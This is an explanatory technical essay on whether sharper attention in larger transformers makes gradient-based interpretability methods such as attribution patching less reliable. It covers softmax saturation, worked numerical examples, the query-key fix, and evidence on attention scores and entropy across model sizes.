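# Whether sharper attention and larger scale make gradient-based interpretability less reliable

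## What is the worry, and what do gradient methods measure?

Gradient-based interpretability estimates which parts of a neural network's input, or which of its internal parts, matter for a given output. A gradient is a slope, the rate at which the output changes when one number inside the network changes very slightly. Researchers use gradients to study large language models because one computation scores every part at once, while changing each part in turn and rerunning the model can take billions of runs. But a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. If the output is flat at first and steep a little further off, a part that matters a great deal gets a score near zero. Some researchers expect this to happen more often as language models grow, because a mechanism called attention may become more sharply focused in larger models, and sharply focused attention barely responds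 to small changes.

### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a number, called a logit, for every possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents as a running sum. Each token starts as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and every layer computes an update and adds it to that vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its final state determines the logits.

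Each layer adds two kinds of update. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number, or neuron, through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Before computing each kind of update, the model rescales the vector to a standard size, so if one contribution to the sum shrinks, the rescaling makes the others larger.

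Attention needs more detail, since the whole argument hangs on it. For the token at position $i$, a head computes a query vector from the residual stream. For that position and every earlier one, it also computes a key vector and a value vector. The attention score of position $j$ is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length $d_k$. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

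$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{a_{ik}}}$$

The head averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the result by one more matrix, and adds it to the residual stream. Queries and keys determine where the head copies information from, while the information itself comes from the values.

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, explains the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ as a remedy for a suspected problem, in which long vectors produce large dot products that push the softmax to places where its gradient is tiny. The idea of flat attention is therefore as old as the transformer, although the concern in 2017 was with training the network rather than explaining it.

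The usual measure of focus is attention entropy. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, define it for one query over $T$ positions as

$$H_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} s_{ij} \log s_{ij}$$

The entropy of a head's attention weights is zero when one position takes all the weight and reaches its maximum, $\log T$, when each of the $T$ positions gets $1/T$. With 1,000 positions, the maximum is about 6.9 (using natural logarithms), while a head that puts 99% of its weight on one token and spreads the rest evenly has an entropy of about 0.13. Because the maximum rises with $T$, raw entropies from prompts of different lengths are not comparable.

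### Scoring tokens

The simplest score is the gradient norm, $\lVert \partial f / \partial x_i \rVert$, where $f$ is the output of interest, such as the probability of the predicted token, and $x_i$ is the vector of input token $i$. It measures how sensitive $f$ is to that vector and has no sign. Input times gradient instead takes the dot product $x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$, which is a linear estimate of how much $f$ would drop if the token's vector shrank to zero.

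Both scores use the slope at a single point, and it is easy to construct a function for which this is misleading. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of $1 - e^{-5x}$, which rises by 0.993 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at 1. Input times gradient therefore attributes about 3% of the change to $x$, although $x$ caused all of it. The slope is small because the function has saturated, meaning that it has levelled off by the time $x$ reaches 1.

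Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients as the remedy. The method picks a baseline input $x'$ that stands for absence, such as a vector of zeros, and averages the slope along the straight line from there to the real input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Their example is a function that rises with slope 1 from $x=0$ to $x=1$ and is flat afterwards. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the plain gradient attributes none of the output to $x$. Along the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages one half. Multiplying this average by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline,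 a property called completeness.

Integrated gradients requires 20 to 300 gradient computations where the simpler scores need one, and someone has to choose a baseline. Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes warn that this choice can change the scores dramatically. The path from the baseline to the input is also odd for text, because the points halfway between a zero vector and a word's embedding do not correspond to any word.

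### Scoring components

Activation patching is the standard experiment for a model's internal parts. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* explains it with two prompts. In the clean prompt, John and Mary go to the store and John gives the bag to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the next word should be "John". The experimenter runs both prompts and stores the internal activations, then runs the corrupted prompt again with one component's activation replaced by its value from the clean run. If the logit of "Mary" rises relative to that of "John", the component carried information about who gave the bag. The effects of whatever the two prompts share, such as the fact that a name should come next, mostly cancel out.

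Each component needs its own forward pass (a complete run of the model), which is practical for a few hundred attention heads. But in *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neurons to patch for a single 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, with each neuron counted once per token position.

Attribution patching is Nanda's shortcut, from a project begun at the AI company Anthropic. It treats the model as a straight line around the corrupted run. With $m$ for the measured output (here the logit difference) and $n$ for a component's activation, the estimated effect of the patch is

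$$\hat{I}(n) = (n_{\text{clean}} - n_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial n}\bigg|_{\text{corrupted}}$$

The estimate multiplies how far the patch moves the activation by the slope at the activation's starting value. This is the same as input times gradient, except that a real alternative value replaces zero. Two forward passes give all the activations, and one backward pass, which works from the output back through the network, gives all the slopes, so these three passes cover every component. For GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimated that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position.

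In GPT-2 Small, a model of about 120 million parameters, the estimates matched real patching well for the outputs, queries, keys and values of attention heads, but badly for the first MLP layer and for the entire residual stream. Nanda also predicted trouble where a behaviour depends on a few attention weights that start very close to zero or one. The estimates were intended as a filter, to select the highest-scoring components for checking by real patching. Saturation produces false negatives, which are worse than false positives for this purpose because the check will expose an unimportant component with a high score, but nobody checks a component that scored near zero.

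### What counts as the right answer

We need a standard to judge whether gradient scores are wrong. The relevant one is faithfulness, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. The paper distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. It also argues for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model will be inaccurate somewhere. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning process directly, so researchers rely on proxies for faithfulness, all of which are open to dispute.

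For components, the usual stand-in is activation patching, which has the strong advantage of being a real intervention. But its results depend on the direction of the patch. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that putting clean activations into a corrupted run finds components that are sufficient for the behaviour, while putting corrupted activations into a clean run finds components that are necessary. If either of two heads can do the job alone, restoring one brings the behaviour back completely and removing one does nothing, so the same head looks either decisive or irrelevant. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, that the choice of metric and of corruption method could also change the conclusions.

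A full account would require patching every combination of components, which Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, put at $2^n$ forward passes for $n$ components. That is out of the question for any real model. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, on which they test their own method, uses a compromise. It keeps the $k$ top-ranked components as they are, patches all the others together, and computes

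$$\text{Faith}(k) = \frac{m_k - m_0}{m_{\text{all}} - m_0}$$

where $m_k$ is the logit difference with $k$ components left alone, $m_0$ the value with everything patched and $m_{\text{all}}$ the value with nothing patched. This tests a ranking as a whole and says little about any single score.

The common test for input tokens is erasure, which means deleting a token and measuring how far the prediction drops. Bau Lab's notes list erasure as "ground truth" but, in the same table, list unnatural inputs as its problem. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that it also assumes each token contributes independently of the others. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an empirical test that would separate faults in the attribution method from faults in the model or the effects of damaging the input.

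The remaining option is to write prompts where the most important input is known in advance. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts in which nearly all the worked examples fit two rules. For instance, turning two letters into four could mean "add two" or "double". One example, which turns three letters into five, shows which rule is right, so a good method should rank it at or near the top. Erasure should be nearly unbeatable on this test, but it often failed. In a task where the rule was either "pick the letter in a certain position" or "pick the odd one out", erasure ranked the decisive example first only 56% of the time for Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. This happened because the model defaulted to the position rule. Without the decisive example, it still answered correctly 98%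 of the time when the position rule was right, but only 0.5% of the time when the odd-one-out rule was right. So in the half of cases where the position rule was right, the example made almost no difference to the answer, and a low score for it was arguably correct.

This illustrates why Jacovi and Goldberg object to using human-provided labels to test faithfulness. A planted answer records what the model should use, which may differ from what it does use. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) avoids this problem by using small hand-built networks whose workings are fully known, but nobody can build a large language model by hand.

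### The chain of claims

The worry about scale is really several claims in a row:

1. Larger models have sharper attention.
2. Sharp attention flattens gradients.
3. Flat gradients give wrong attributions.
4. So attributions get worse as models grow.

Larger scale might also make gradient methods less reliable without any sharpening, because larger models might contain more redundancy, meaning several components that can do the same job. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an analogy from Judea Pearl. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would have killed him. Stopping only one soldier would not save the prisoner, so each soldier looks innocent when tested separately. Gradients can miss redundant components for the same reason, since they measure the effect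 of changing one thing at a time. Ordinary one-at-a-time patching has the same problem, because other components can make up for the missing one, which researchers call self-repair. Gradient scores and patching can therefore agree perfectly and both be wrong when components are redundant, whereas saturation typically makes them disagree.

Each step in the numbered list can fail independently of the others. For the step from size to sharpness, Zhai and colleagues prove that the lowest possible attention entropy falls exponentially as the query and key matrices grow in strength. But a head's actual entropy can be far above that minimum, so establishing that its attention is sharp requires measuring the entropy, not just showing that the weights are large.

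The claim that sharp attention leads to flat gradients has a mathematical basis, since the slope of the softmax shrinks as a weight approaches zero or one. Yet Zhai and colleagues report that gradient norms tend to be high when attention entropy collapses during training. Those are training gradients, not attribution scores, so the finding doesn't refute the claim, but it does show that a network can have large gradients overall even when one part of it is flat.

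A near-zero gradient does not always give a wrong estimate. If a component's activation is in a flat region and patching keeps it there, the true effect and the estimate are both near zero. Kramár and colleagues locate the error in a narrower case, where the clean activation is in the flat region and the replacement is outside it. How often that happens depends on both the prompts and the model. If saturation shrank every score by the same factor, the ranking would not change.

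Finally, finding that gradient methods do worse in larger models would not by itself show that sharper attention is the cause. Ye and colleagues found that the methods tended to do worse in their larger models, but they did not test whether sharper attention was the reason. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) described saturation before the transformer existed, in a language model built on an LSTM, an earlier design that processes words one at a time. The gradients in that model were too small, relative to the prediction scores, to make much sense of.

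## Why can a sharply focused softmax mislead a gradient?

A softmax turns scores of any size into weights between 0 and 1, so its curve levels off at both ends. Once a token holds 99.97% of a head's attention, raising its score or lowering it slightly barely changes that weight. The gradient is therefore close to zero, yet patching can change a score enough to move the head's attention off the token altogether.

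### The slope of the softmax

Take a single query, with attention score $a_j$ and attention weight $s_j$ for position $j$, and lump the other positions together as $M = \sum_{k \neq j} e^{a_k}$. Then

$$s_j = \frac{e^{a_j}}{e^{a_j} + M}$$

By the quotient rule, the derivative of $s_j$ with respect to its own score is $e^{a_j} M / (e^{a_j} + M)^2$. The factor $M/(e^{a_j} + M)$ is just the share of attention that goes to the other positions, $1 - s_j$. For the weight of some other position $k$, only the denominator depends on $a_j$. The results, which *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) also lists, are

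$$\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial a_j} = s_j(1 - s_j), \qquad \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial a_j} = -s_j s_k \quad (k \neq j)$$

If only one key changes, $M$ is a constant. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{a_j}$ then gives

$$s_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_j - c)}}, \qquad c = \log M$$

This is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. The constant $c$ is the combined score of all the other keys, and the token gets half the attention when its score equals $c$. Wang, Liu and Liu (2021) calculate in *Escaping the Gradient Vanishing* that the slope is greatest at that point, where it is 1/4. The slope falls to 0.09 when the weight reaches 0.9, and to about 0.01 when the weight reaches 0.99.

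Wang and colleagues found that most of the softmax gradients in a small image-recognition transformer were very small even early in training, despite the division by the square root of the vector length. Small gradients slow learning, but they are accurate for the small steps that training takes. Attribution patching, however, uses the same gradients to predict the effect of one large change.

To get from attention weights to the model's output $m$, write $g_k$ for the slope of $m$ with respect to the weight on position $k$. Edin and colleagues combine the derivatives above into

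$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k (g_j - g_k)$$

Raising one score moves attention to position $j$ from everywhere else, so the effect depends on how much more position $j$ contributes than the positions that lose weight. The result is tiny if $s_j$ is tiny. It is also tiny if $s_j$ is close to 1, because the other positions have hardly any weight left to lose. (It can vanish between positions with similar values too, but that is a redundancy problem and can happen without any saturation.)

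### A worked example

If the other keys have a combined score of $c = 0$ and one key changes, only that token's score moves. The gradient's prediction is the slope at the starting score times the distance moved.

| Score before | Score after | Weight before | Weight after | True change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −2 | 0.9997 | 0.119 | −0.88 | −0.003 |
| −2 | 8 | 0.119 | 0.9997 | +0.88 | +1.05 |
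| 0 | −10 | 0.5 | 0.00005 | −0.50 | −2.5 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.9997 | 0.9975 | −0.002 | −0.0007 |
| −0.85 | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.40 | +0.36 |

In the first row, the head almost completely stops attending to the token, but the gradient predicts less than half a percent of the change. A ranking based on this estimate would put the token's key near the bottom.

The second row is the same patch in reverse. The starting point is now on the slope, so the prediction is too high by about a fifth and would take the weight to 1.17, which is impossible. The error is larger in the third row because the patch starts at the steepest point and ends far along the flat part. The gradient overestimates the change fivefold, giving a predicted weight of −2. Nanda describes both errors in general terms, saying that a linear estimate misses the effect of patches that leave a saturated region and overestimates the effect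 of patches that enter one.

The fourth row starts from the same saturated weight as the first. Its prediction is off by a factor of three, but the predicted and actual values are both too small to matter. In the last row, an attention weight goes from 0.3 to 0.7, the kind of change Nanda expected attribution patching to handle well, and the estimate is within about 11%.

So the error depends on where the patch starts and ends, which makes the direction of patching important. Suppose a head focuses on one token in the clean prompt but not in the corrupted one. If the experimenter patches corrupted activations into the clean run, the gradient comes from the flat part of the curve and the estimate is a false negative. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run overestimates the effect for the same head and pair of prompts.

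It also means that attention entropy is a poor guide to the size of the error. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 positions has the highest possible entropy, yet the gradient can miss nearly all of a patch's effect. Each weight is 0.001, so the slope for each score is also about 0.001. If a patch raises one score by 10, that token's weight jumps to 0.96, while the gradient predicts an increase of only 0.01. A head that splits its attention equally between two of the 1,000 tokens has only a tenth of the maximum entropy, but both of those scores are at the steepest point of the curve.

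*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a patch must change a token's score by about $\log(1/\alpha)$ to make a small attention weight $\alpha$ large. For a weight of 0.001, that is 6.9. Substantially lowering a weight $s_j$ that is close to 1 takes a change of about $\log(1/(1 - s_j))$, which is 8 for the focused token in the table.

Sharper attention can also make gradients more accurate. If the token starts at a score of 20 instead of 8, the same drop of 10 leaves its weight above 0.9999, so the gradient's prediction of almost no change is correct. The false negative becomes a true negative because the patch no longer moves the score to the edge of the flat region.

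The outcome is different if the patches grow along with the scores. Suppose there is only one other key, with a score of 0, and all the model's attention scores double. A patch that moved a score from 8 to −2 now moves it from 16 to −4. The true change in the weight rises to 0.98, while the predicted change falls to about 0.000002. Doubling the scores therefore makes the false negative more severe, whereas sharpening the starting attention alone can remove it. To tell these cases apart in a large model, one has to know how far its scores move between the two prompts as well as how focused its attention is.

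### Why queries and keys are exposed and values are not

A change to a query or key has to pass through the softmax, which turns scores into weights, but a change to a value does not. A head's output before its final matrix is $\sum_j s_j v_j$. With the weights $s_j$ fixed, changing $v_j$ by $\Delta v_j$ changes this sum by exactly $s_j \Delta v_j$, so a linear approximation introduces no error up to that point. Nanda suggests freezing all the attention weights because this makes each head a purely linear function of its input.

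Sharp attention preserves the gradient through the values, so if a token has an attention weight of 0.9997, its value gets nearly full credit for whatever the head copies. But the components that directed the head to that token get almost no credit.

Patching a query is a little more complicated than patching a key, because every score for that query moves at once. *Echo* (2026), a paper on memory without attention's stored keys and values, derives the exact derivative of a head's output $y$ with respect to its query:

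$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial q} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} V^{\top} S K, \qquad S = \text{diag}(s) - s s^{\top}$$

The rows of $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values. The matrix $S$ contains the softmax derivatives from before. It approaches zero as all the attention weight concentrates on one position, so the query gradient does too, however different the keys and values are.

Query patches can also cause larger changes in attention scores. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and the first token's attention score is 8 higher than the second's. If the new query makes the second token's score 8 higher instead, the gap between them has changed by 16. Nearly all the attention moves to the second token, but the gradient predicts a shift of only 0.005.

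The John and Mary task contains this kind of dependence. In his analysis of GPT-2 Small, Nanda traces how earlier heads use the queries to pass information about the repeated name to the heads that copy a name into the answer. An estimate that lost the query path would miss those earlier heads' contribution. In this case the estimates mostly captured it despite the risk of saturation, as those for queries and keys agreed well with real patching.

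How much this matters for a whole circuit depends on how much of the effect runs through the attention weights. *Whose Effect Is It?* found that freezing those weights preserved 90% of the effect of swapping a model's whole internal state at once. Most of that effect bypassed the softmax, so a bad estimate of the weights could cause only a limited error. That limit doesn't apply to a patch to a single query or key, which can reach the output only through the attention weights.

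### False negatives in Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for the problem in Pythia-12B, the largest open Pythia model they tested. They treated each head's query, key, value and output at each token position as separate components. In one pair of prompts, the model has to name the country a city is in. The clean prompt names Barcelona, so the answer is Spain, and the other names Beijing, so the answer is China. They patched activations from the Beijing run into the Barcelona run one component at a time and measured how much each patch changed the log probability of "Spain".

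They then plotted each component's true rank against its rank under attribution patching. The method ranked many components with large true effects too low. These false negatives were especially common among the queries and keys, where saturation would cause them.

To test this explanation, they coloured each query and key by the largest change that patching it caused in any attention weight. Many of the false negatives had large changes, which matches the first row of the table, where the attention changes but the gradient predicts that it won't. The large changes also rule out the harmless case in the fourth row, where the softmax is flat and stays flat.

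This is only a correlation. A component that shifts a lot of attention might be hard to estimate for other reasons, such as how later layers respond to the shift. More convincing evidence comes from Kramár and colleagues, who corrected only the softmax step and got fewer false negatives. They then added a second correction for components whose positive and negative effects nearly cancel, but most of the improvement on this prompt pair came from the softmax correction.

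### Recomputing the softmax

The softmax correction, called the query-key fix, is simple in principle. The softmax is cheap to compute, so there is no need to approximate it. For a query, the procedure is:

1. Run both prompts, storing the queries, keys and attention weights.
2. Combine the replacement query with the clean keys and compute the new attention weights exactly.
3. Subtract the clean weights, and multiply each difference by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight.

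In symbols, the estimate for replacing a query $q$ is

$$\hat{I}_{\text{fix}}(q) = \sum_k \left(s_k^{\text{patched}} - s_k^{\text{clean}}\right) \frac{\partial m}{\partial s_k}\bigg|_{\text{clean}}$$

The first factor is now exact, and only the part of the network after the attention weights remains a straight line.

If the output rises in proportion to the token's attention weight, by 3 as the weight goes from 0 to 1, then the earlier patch from 8 to −2 has a true effect of $-0.88 \times 3 = -2.64$. Ordinary attribution patching multiplies the slopes together and gets −0.01. The query-key fix recomputes the weight, so it uses the actual drop of 0.88 and gets −2.64. For the patch from 0 to −10, ordinary attribution patching gets −7.5 and the fix gets the true effect of −1.5, so the fix corrects overestimates as well as false negatives.

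Keys are harder to handle because each key affects attention at its own position and every later one, so the estimate has to add up the effects on all of those queries. The naive method computes a new set of weights for up to $T$ queries for each of the $T$ keys, and each set contains up to $T$ numbers, so the work grows as $T^3$.

Kramár and colleagues bring this down to $T^2$ using the sigmoid. When one key changes, the other weights keep their proportions to each other, so it is enough to work out the changed token's own weight:

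$$s_j^{\text{patched}} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{s_j}{1 - s_j} + \Delta a_j\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid with $c = 0$ and $\Delta a_j$ is the change in score. In the example, the logarithm is 8 and the change is −10, so the new weight is $\sigma(-2) = 0.119$, as before. The other tokens' combined weight rises from 0.0003 to 0.88, and each of their weights grows by the same factor, about 2,600.

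With this shortcut, correcting every query and key in the model takes less computation than two forward passes. Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so ordinary attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four. The correction therefore increases the total computation by less than half.

The recalculation takes little compute when researchers score individual components. To map a circuit, they often score the connections between pairs of components instead, and each connection into a query or key then needs its own recalculation. Based on the compute formula from Kramár and colleagues, that part of the work takes about 50 times more compute for a 100-token prompt, assuming key vectors of at least 64 numbers.

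The fix is also limited to queries and keys that feed directly into the softmax. If the patched component is an MLP neuron or the output of an earlier head, the change still passes through later attention layers, and the estimate treats all of those layers as linear. MLP neurons also have flat regions, which Kramár and colleagues partly avoid by patching each neuron after its nonlinear function instead of before it.

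The last factor in the formula is still a gradient, even for queries and keys. If the output barely responds to the attention weight near 0.9997 but drops sharply once the weight falls below one half, the fix will multiply the correct change of −0.88 by a slope close to zero and miss the effect again. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that most of the error in attribution patching comes from this downstream part of the network, and they call earlier local corrections incomplete for that reason. But they left the query-key fix out of their comparison of methods because it works at a different level of detail, so their result gives reason to doubt that the fix is enough without measuring how well it works.

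The direct evidence for the fix comes from only a handful of prompt pairs and prompt templates in a single model family, and Kramár and colleagues say they cannot rule out different behaviour in state-of-the-art models. They checked whether the important components ranked near the top, but not whether the estimated effects were the right size. The direction of patching also mattered in a way that the softmax curve doesn't obviously explain. On prompts like the John and Mary one, their full set of corrections did notably worse when they patched clean activations into the corrupted run, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

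## Does attention become sharper as models grow?

Nobody has shown that attention becomes sharper as models grow. In some experiments, attention scores grew with model size, sometimes enough to ruin the training run, but developers now limit them. Large scores also don't guarantee sharp attention. The few measurements of attention entropy in finished models show no clear trend with size. There is better evidence that attention sharpens during training and spreads out over longer texts.

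### Large scores, low entropy and high weights

Researchers call attention "sharp" or "peaked" when the scores are large, when the entropy is low, or when one token has a very high weight. A head can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a head whose scores are all 1,000 spreads its attention evenly. Heads with the same highest weight can also have very different entropies. If a head gives half its attention to one token, its entropy is 0.69 when the other half goes to a second token and 3.8 when the other half is spread evenly over 500 tokens.

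To see how large the scores need to be, take $N$ keys, of which one leads all the others by the same gap $\Delta$. For that key to get a weight of $1-\varepsilon$, the gap must be

$$\Delta = \log(N-1) + \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

| Number of keys | Gap needed for a weight of 0.99 | Weight if the gap is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.996 |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 0.957 |
| 100,000 | 16.1 | 0.18 |
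| 1,000,000 | 18.4 | 0.02 |

The lower bound on entropy from Zhai and colleagues describes this same situation. Let $\sigma$ be the strength of the combined query and key matrices multiplied by the strength of $XX^{\top}$, where the rows of $X$ are the token vectors and strength means the most a matrix can stretch a vector. For $T$ tokens,

$$H_i \ge \log\big(1+(T-1)\beta\big) + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{T(T-1)}\,\beta}{1+(T-1)\beta}, \qquad \beta = e^{-\sigma\sqrt{T/(T-1)}}$$

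The right-hand side is the entropy of a head in which one key's logit exceeds every other key's by almost exactly $\sigma$. With 1,000 tokens, the minimum entropy is 6.4 when $\sigma$ is 5, 0.48 when $\sigma$ is 10, and 0.00004 when $\sigma$ is 20.

The bound is tight (some weights and inputs reach it), but it doesn't help much in comparing real models. If each token vector has 1,000 numbers with an average square of 1, the strength of $XX^{\top}$ for a 1,000-token prompt is at least 1,000. Unless the query and key matrices are very weak, $\sigma$ will be far above 20, even after the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The minimum entropy is then practically zero for both small and large models.

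### Score growth in large training runs

The concern that attention sharpens as models grow comes partly from a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) report that Dehghani and colleagues saw attention scores grow while training this model, until each query put nearly all its attention weight on one position. Dehghani and colleagues solved the problem with query-key normalization, which rescales every query and key to a standard size before the model takes their dot product.

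Zhai and colleagues named this state entropy collapse and deliberately caused it in a smaller vision transformer by multiplying all its attention scores by 10 partway through training. When they did this at epoch 10 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), entropy in the first layer dropped to nearly zero and training became unstable. When they did it at epoch 50, the drop was milder and the model recovered, but it ended up less accurate than a model trained without this change.

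They also give a reason to expect trouble in wider models. Under Adam, the usual training algorithm, the strength of a typical update grows roughly with the square root of the matrix's width. The query and key matrices of a wider model could therefore strengthen faster at the same learning rate (the setting that scales each update).

Wortsman and colleagues tested the effect of model size by training language models similar to GPT-2 at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. Without query-key normalization, larger models broke down at lower learning rates, but with it even a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully at 0.3. They also recorded the highest attention score in the first layer after 2,000 steps, and every run with a score above 10,000 eventually diverged (its loss blew up). They fitted a curve to results from the smaller models and predicted that a 4.8-billion-parameter model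 would exceed 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained that model, it diverged, and its highest score was close to the prediction.

That is good evidence that scores grow with model size when the learning rate stays the same. But the learning rate mattered too. In one comparison, a model a thousand times smaller than the largest also diverged at a high enough rate. Developers can lower the rate for larger models, so the trend may not hold for the models they release. The measurements also come from early in training and from the layer that usually has the largest scores.

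It is unclear whether flat attention caused the failures, because the same instability appeared in a version of attention without a softmax, where this kind of saturation cannot occur. A collapsed training run is also a poor guide to a finished model. People use gradient methods to interpret models that trained successfully, where something kept the scores under control.

### How developers limit scores

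Query-key normalization is now common. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* uses the version from Google's Gemma 3 (2025), and the OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI also normalize queries and keys. Another method, capping, replaces each score $a$ with $c\tanh(a/c)$, which leaves small scores almost unchanged and keeps all scores between $-c$ and $c$. With a cap of 50, a score of 5 becomes 4.98 and a score of 400 becomes 50.

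A third method, QK-Clip, comes from Kimi K2, a model that Moonshot AI released in 2025. After a training step, if a head's highest score exceeds a threshold, QK-Clip shrinks that head's query and key weight matrices just enough to bring the score back down to the threshold. For a threshold of 100 and a highest score of 400, it halves both matrices. Models like Kimi K2 need an alternative to normalization because they store keys in a compressed form to save memory, and normalizing the keys would require unpacking them whenever the model generates text (Anson and Aitchison, 2025, *Controlling changes to attention logits*).

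These methods make training more stable. *Methods of Improving LLM Training Stability* (Rybakov, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that an 830-million-parameter model diverged at a learning rate of 0.008 when nothing limited the scores. Either normalization or a cap of 50 raised the highest tested rate that worked to 0.04, and using both raised it to 0.06. Clipping did less well in Anson and Aitchison's experiments with models of about 1 billion parameters. With either threshold from the Kimi K2 work, 30 or 100, training was still unstable at their highest learning rate, 0.03.

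However, a score limit that keeps training stable is usually far too loose to prevent saturation. With a cap of 50, two scores can still differ by almost 100, while a gap of 18.4 is enough to put 99% of the attention on one token out of a million. Normalization alone still allows sharp attention. If queries and keys have 64 numbers each and no further scaling, scores can range from −8 to 8. With the maximum gap of 16, one key can receive 99% of the weight among about 90,000 keys.

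Normalization usually comes with learned gains, which are numbers that multiply the normalized queries and keys. Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, point out that the length of a query controls how sharp its attention is, because doubling the length doubles every gap between scores. Normalization prevents individual tokens from changing sharpness this way, but a learned gain can still widen the gaps for all tokens at once, and the method doesn't stop the gain from growing during training.

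Gains have grown greatly in at least one model, though not a language model. In *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular*, Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to make predictions from tables of data. When they used a less precise number format, the gain (a learned scaling factor) in one layer grew to about 30 times its value under the more precise format, and predictions got worse. This was a numerical accident in a model with at most 214 million parameters, so it doesn't show that gains usually grow.

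The closest evidence from a language model comes from OLMo-2-13B. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, found that some of its attention heads were sharply focused even though the model normalizes its queries and keys. In one early-layer head, the spread of the attention scores was still growing late in training, which either the normalization gains or closer alignment between queries and keys could have caused.

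Some finished models work well despite very large attention scores. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a highest score of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Between 26 and 28 of its heads had scores above 100, and further training changed the highest score by no more than 1%. The paper attributes these scores to attention sinks and to biases, which are constants the model adds to its queries and keys.

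Because of the biases, a highest score of 4,800 could come with much smaller gaps between tokens' scores. Adding the same constant to every key adds the same amount to every score for a given query, which does not change the softmax output. The cancellation is not exact in Qwen2.5, because the model also rotates its queries and keys according to their position in the text.

### Entropy in models of different sizes

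There appears to be no clean scaling curve of attention entropy against model size. Producing one would require testing several models from one family, trained with the same recipe, on the same texts at the same length. Liu and colleagues come closest. They measured the entropy of every head in three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on passages of 2,048 tokens, and compared it with a threshold for focused attention. The threshold corresponds to random scores with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\log n}$ for $n$ keys, or about 3.9 for 2,048 keys.

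All three models had heads below the threshold, particularly in their later layers. Liu and colleagues reasonably conclude that peaked attention is not an artifact of scale, since a model with 160 million parameters already has it. But they checked only whether focused heads exist, which is all their theory requires, and not whether such heads become more common as models grow. They say they did not explore the effects of model size.

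Their results for OLMo-2-13B suggest that model family may matter more than size. That model is about the same size as Pythia-12B, yet the heads in its later layers fall only slightly below the threshold, if at all, while many of Pythia's fall well below it. OLMo-2-13B's most focused heads are in its early layers. Liu and colleagues suggest query-key normalization, a higher learning rate and a different arrangement of attention heads as possible reasons.

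Architecture also seems to matter. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) compares two Qwen3 models that differ in width but have the same number of layers and heads. Their entropies were very similar head by head, while Llama 3.2 1B had a different pattern. Two models are not enough to rule out a size effect.

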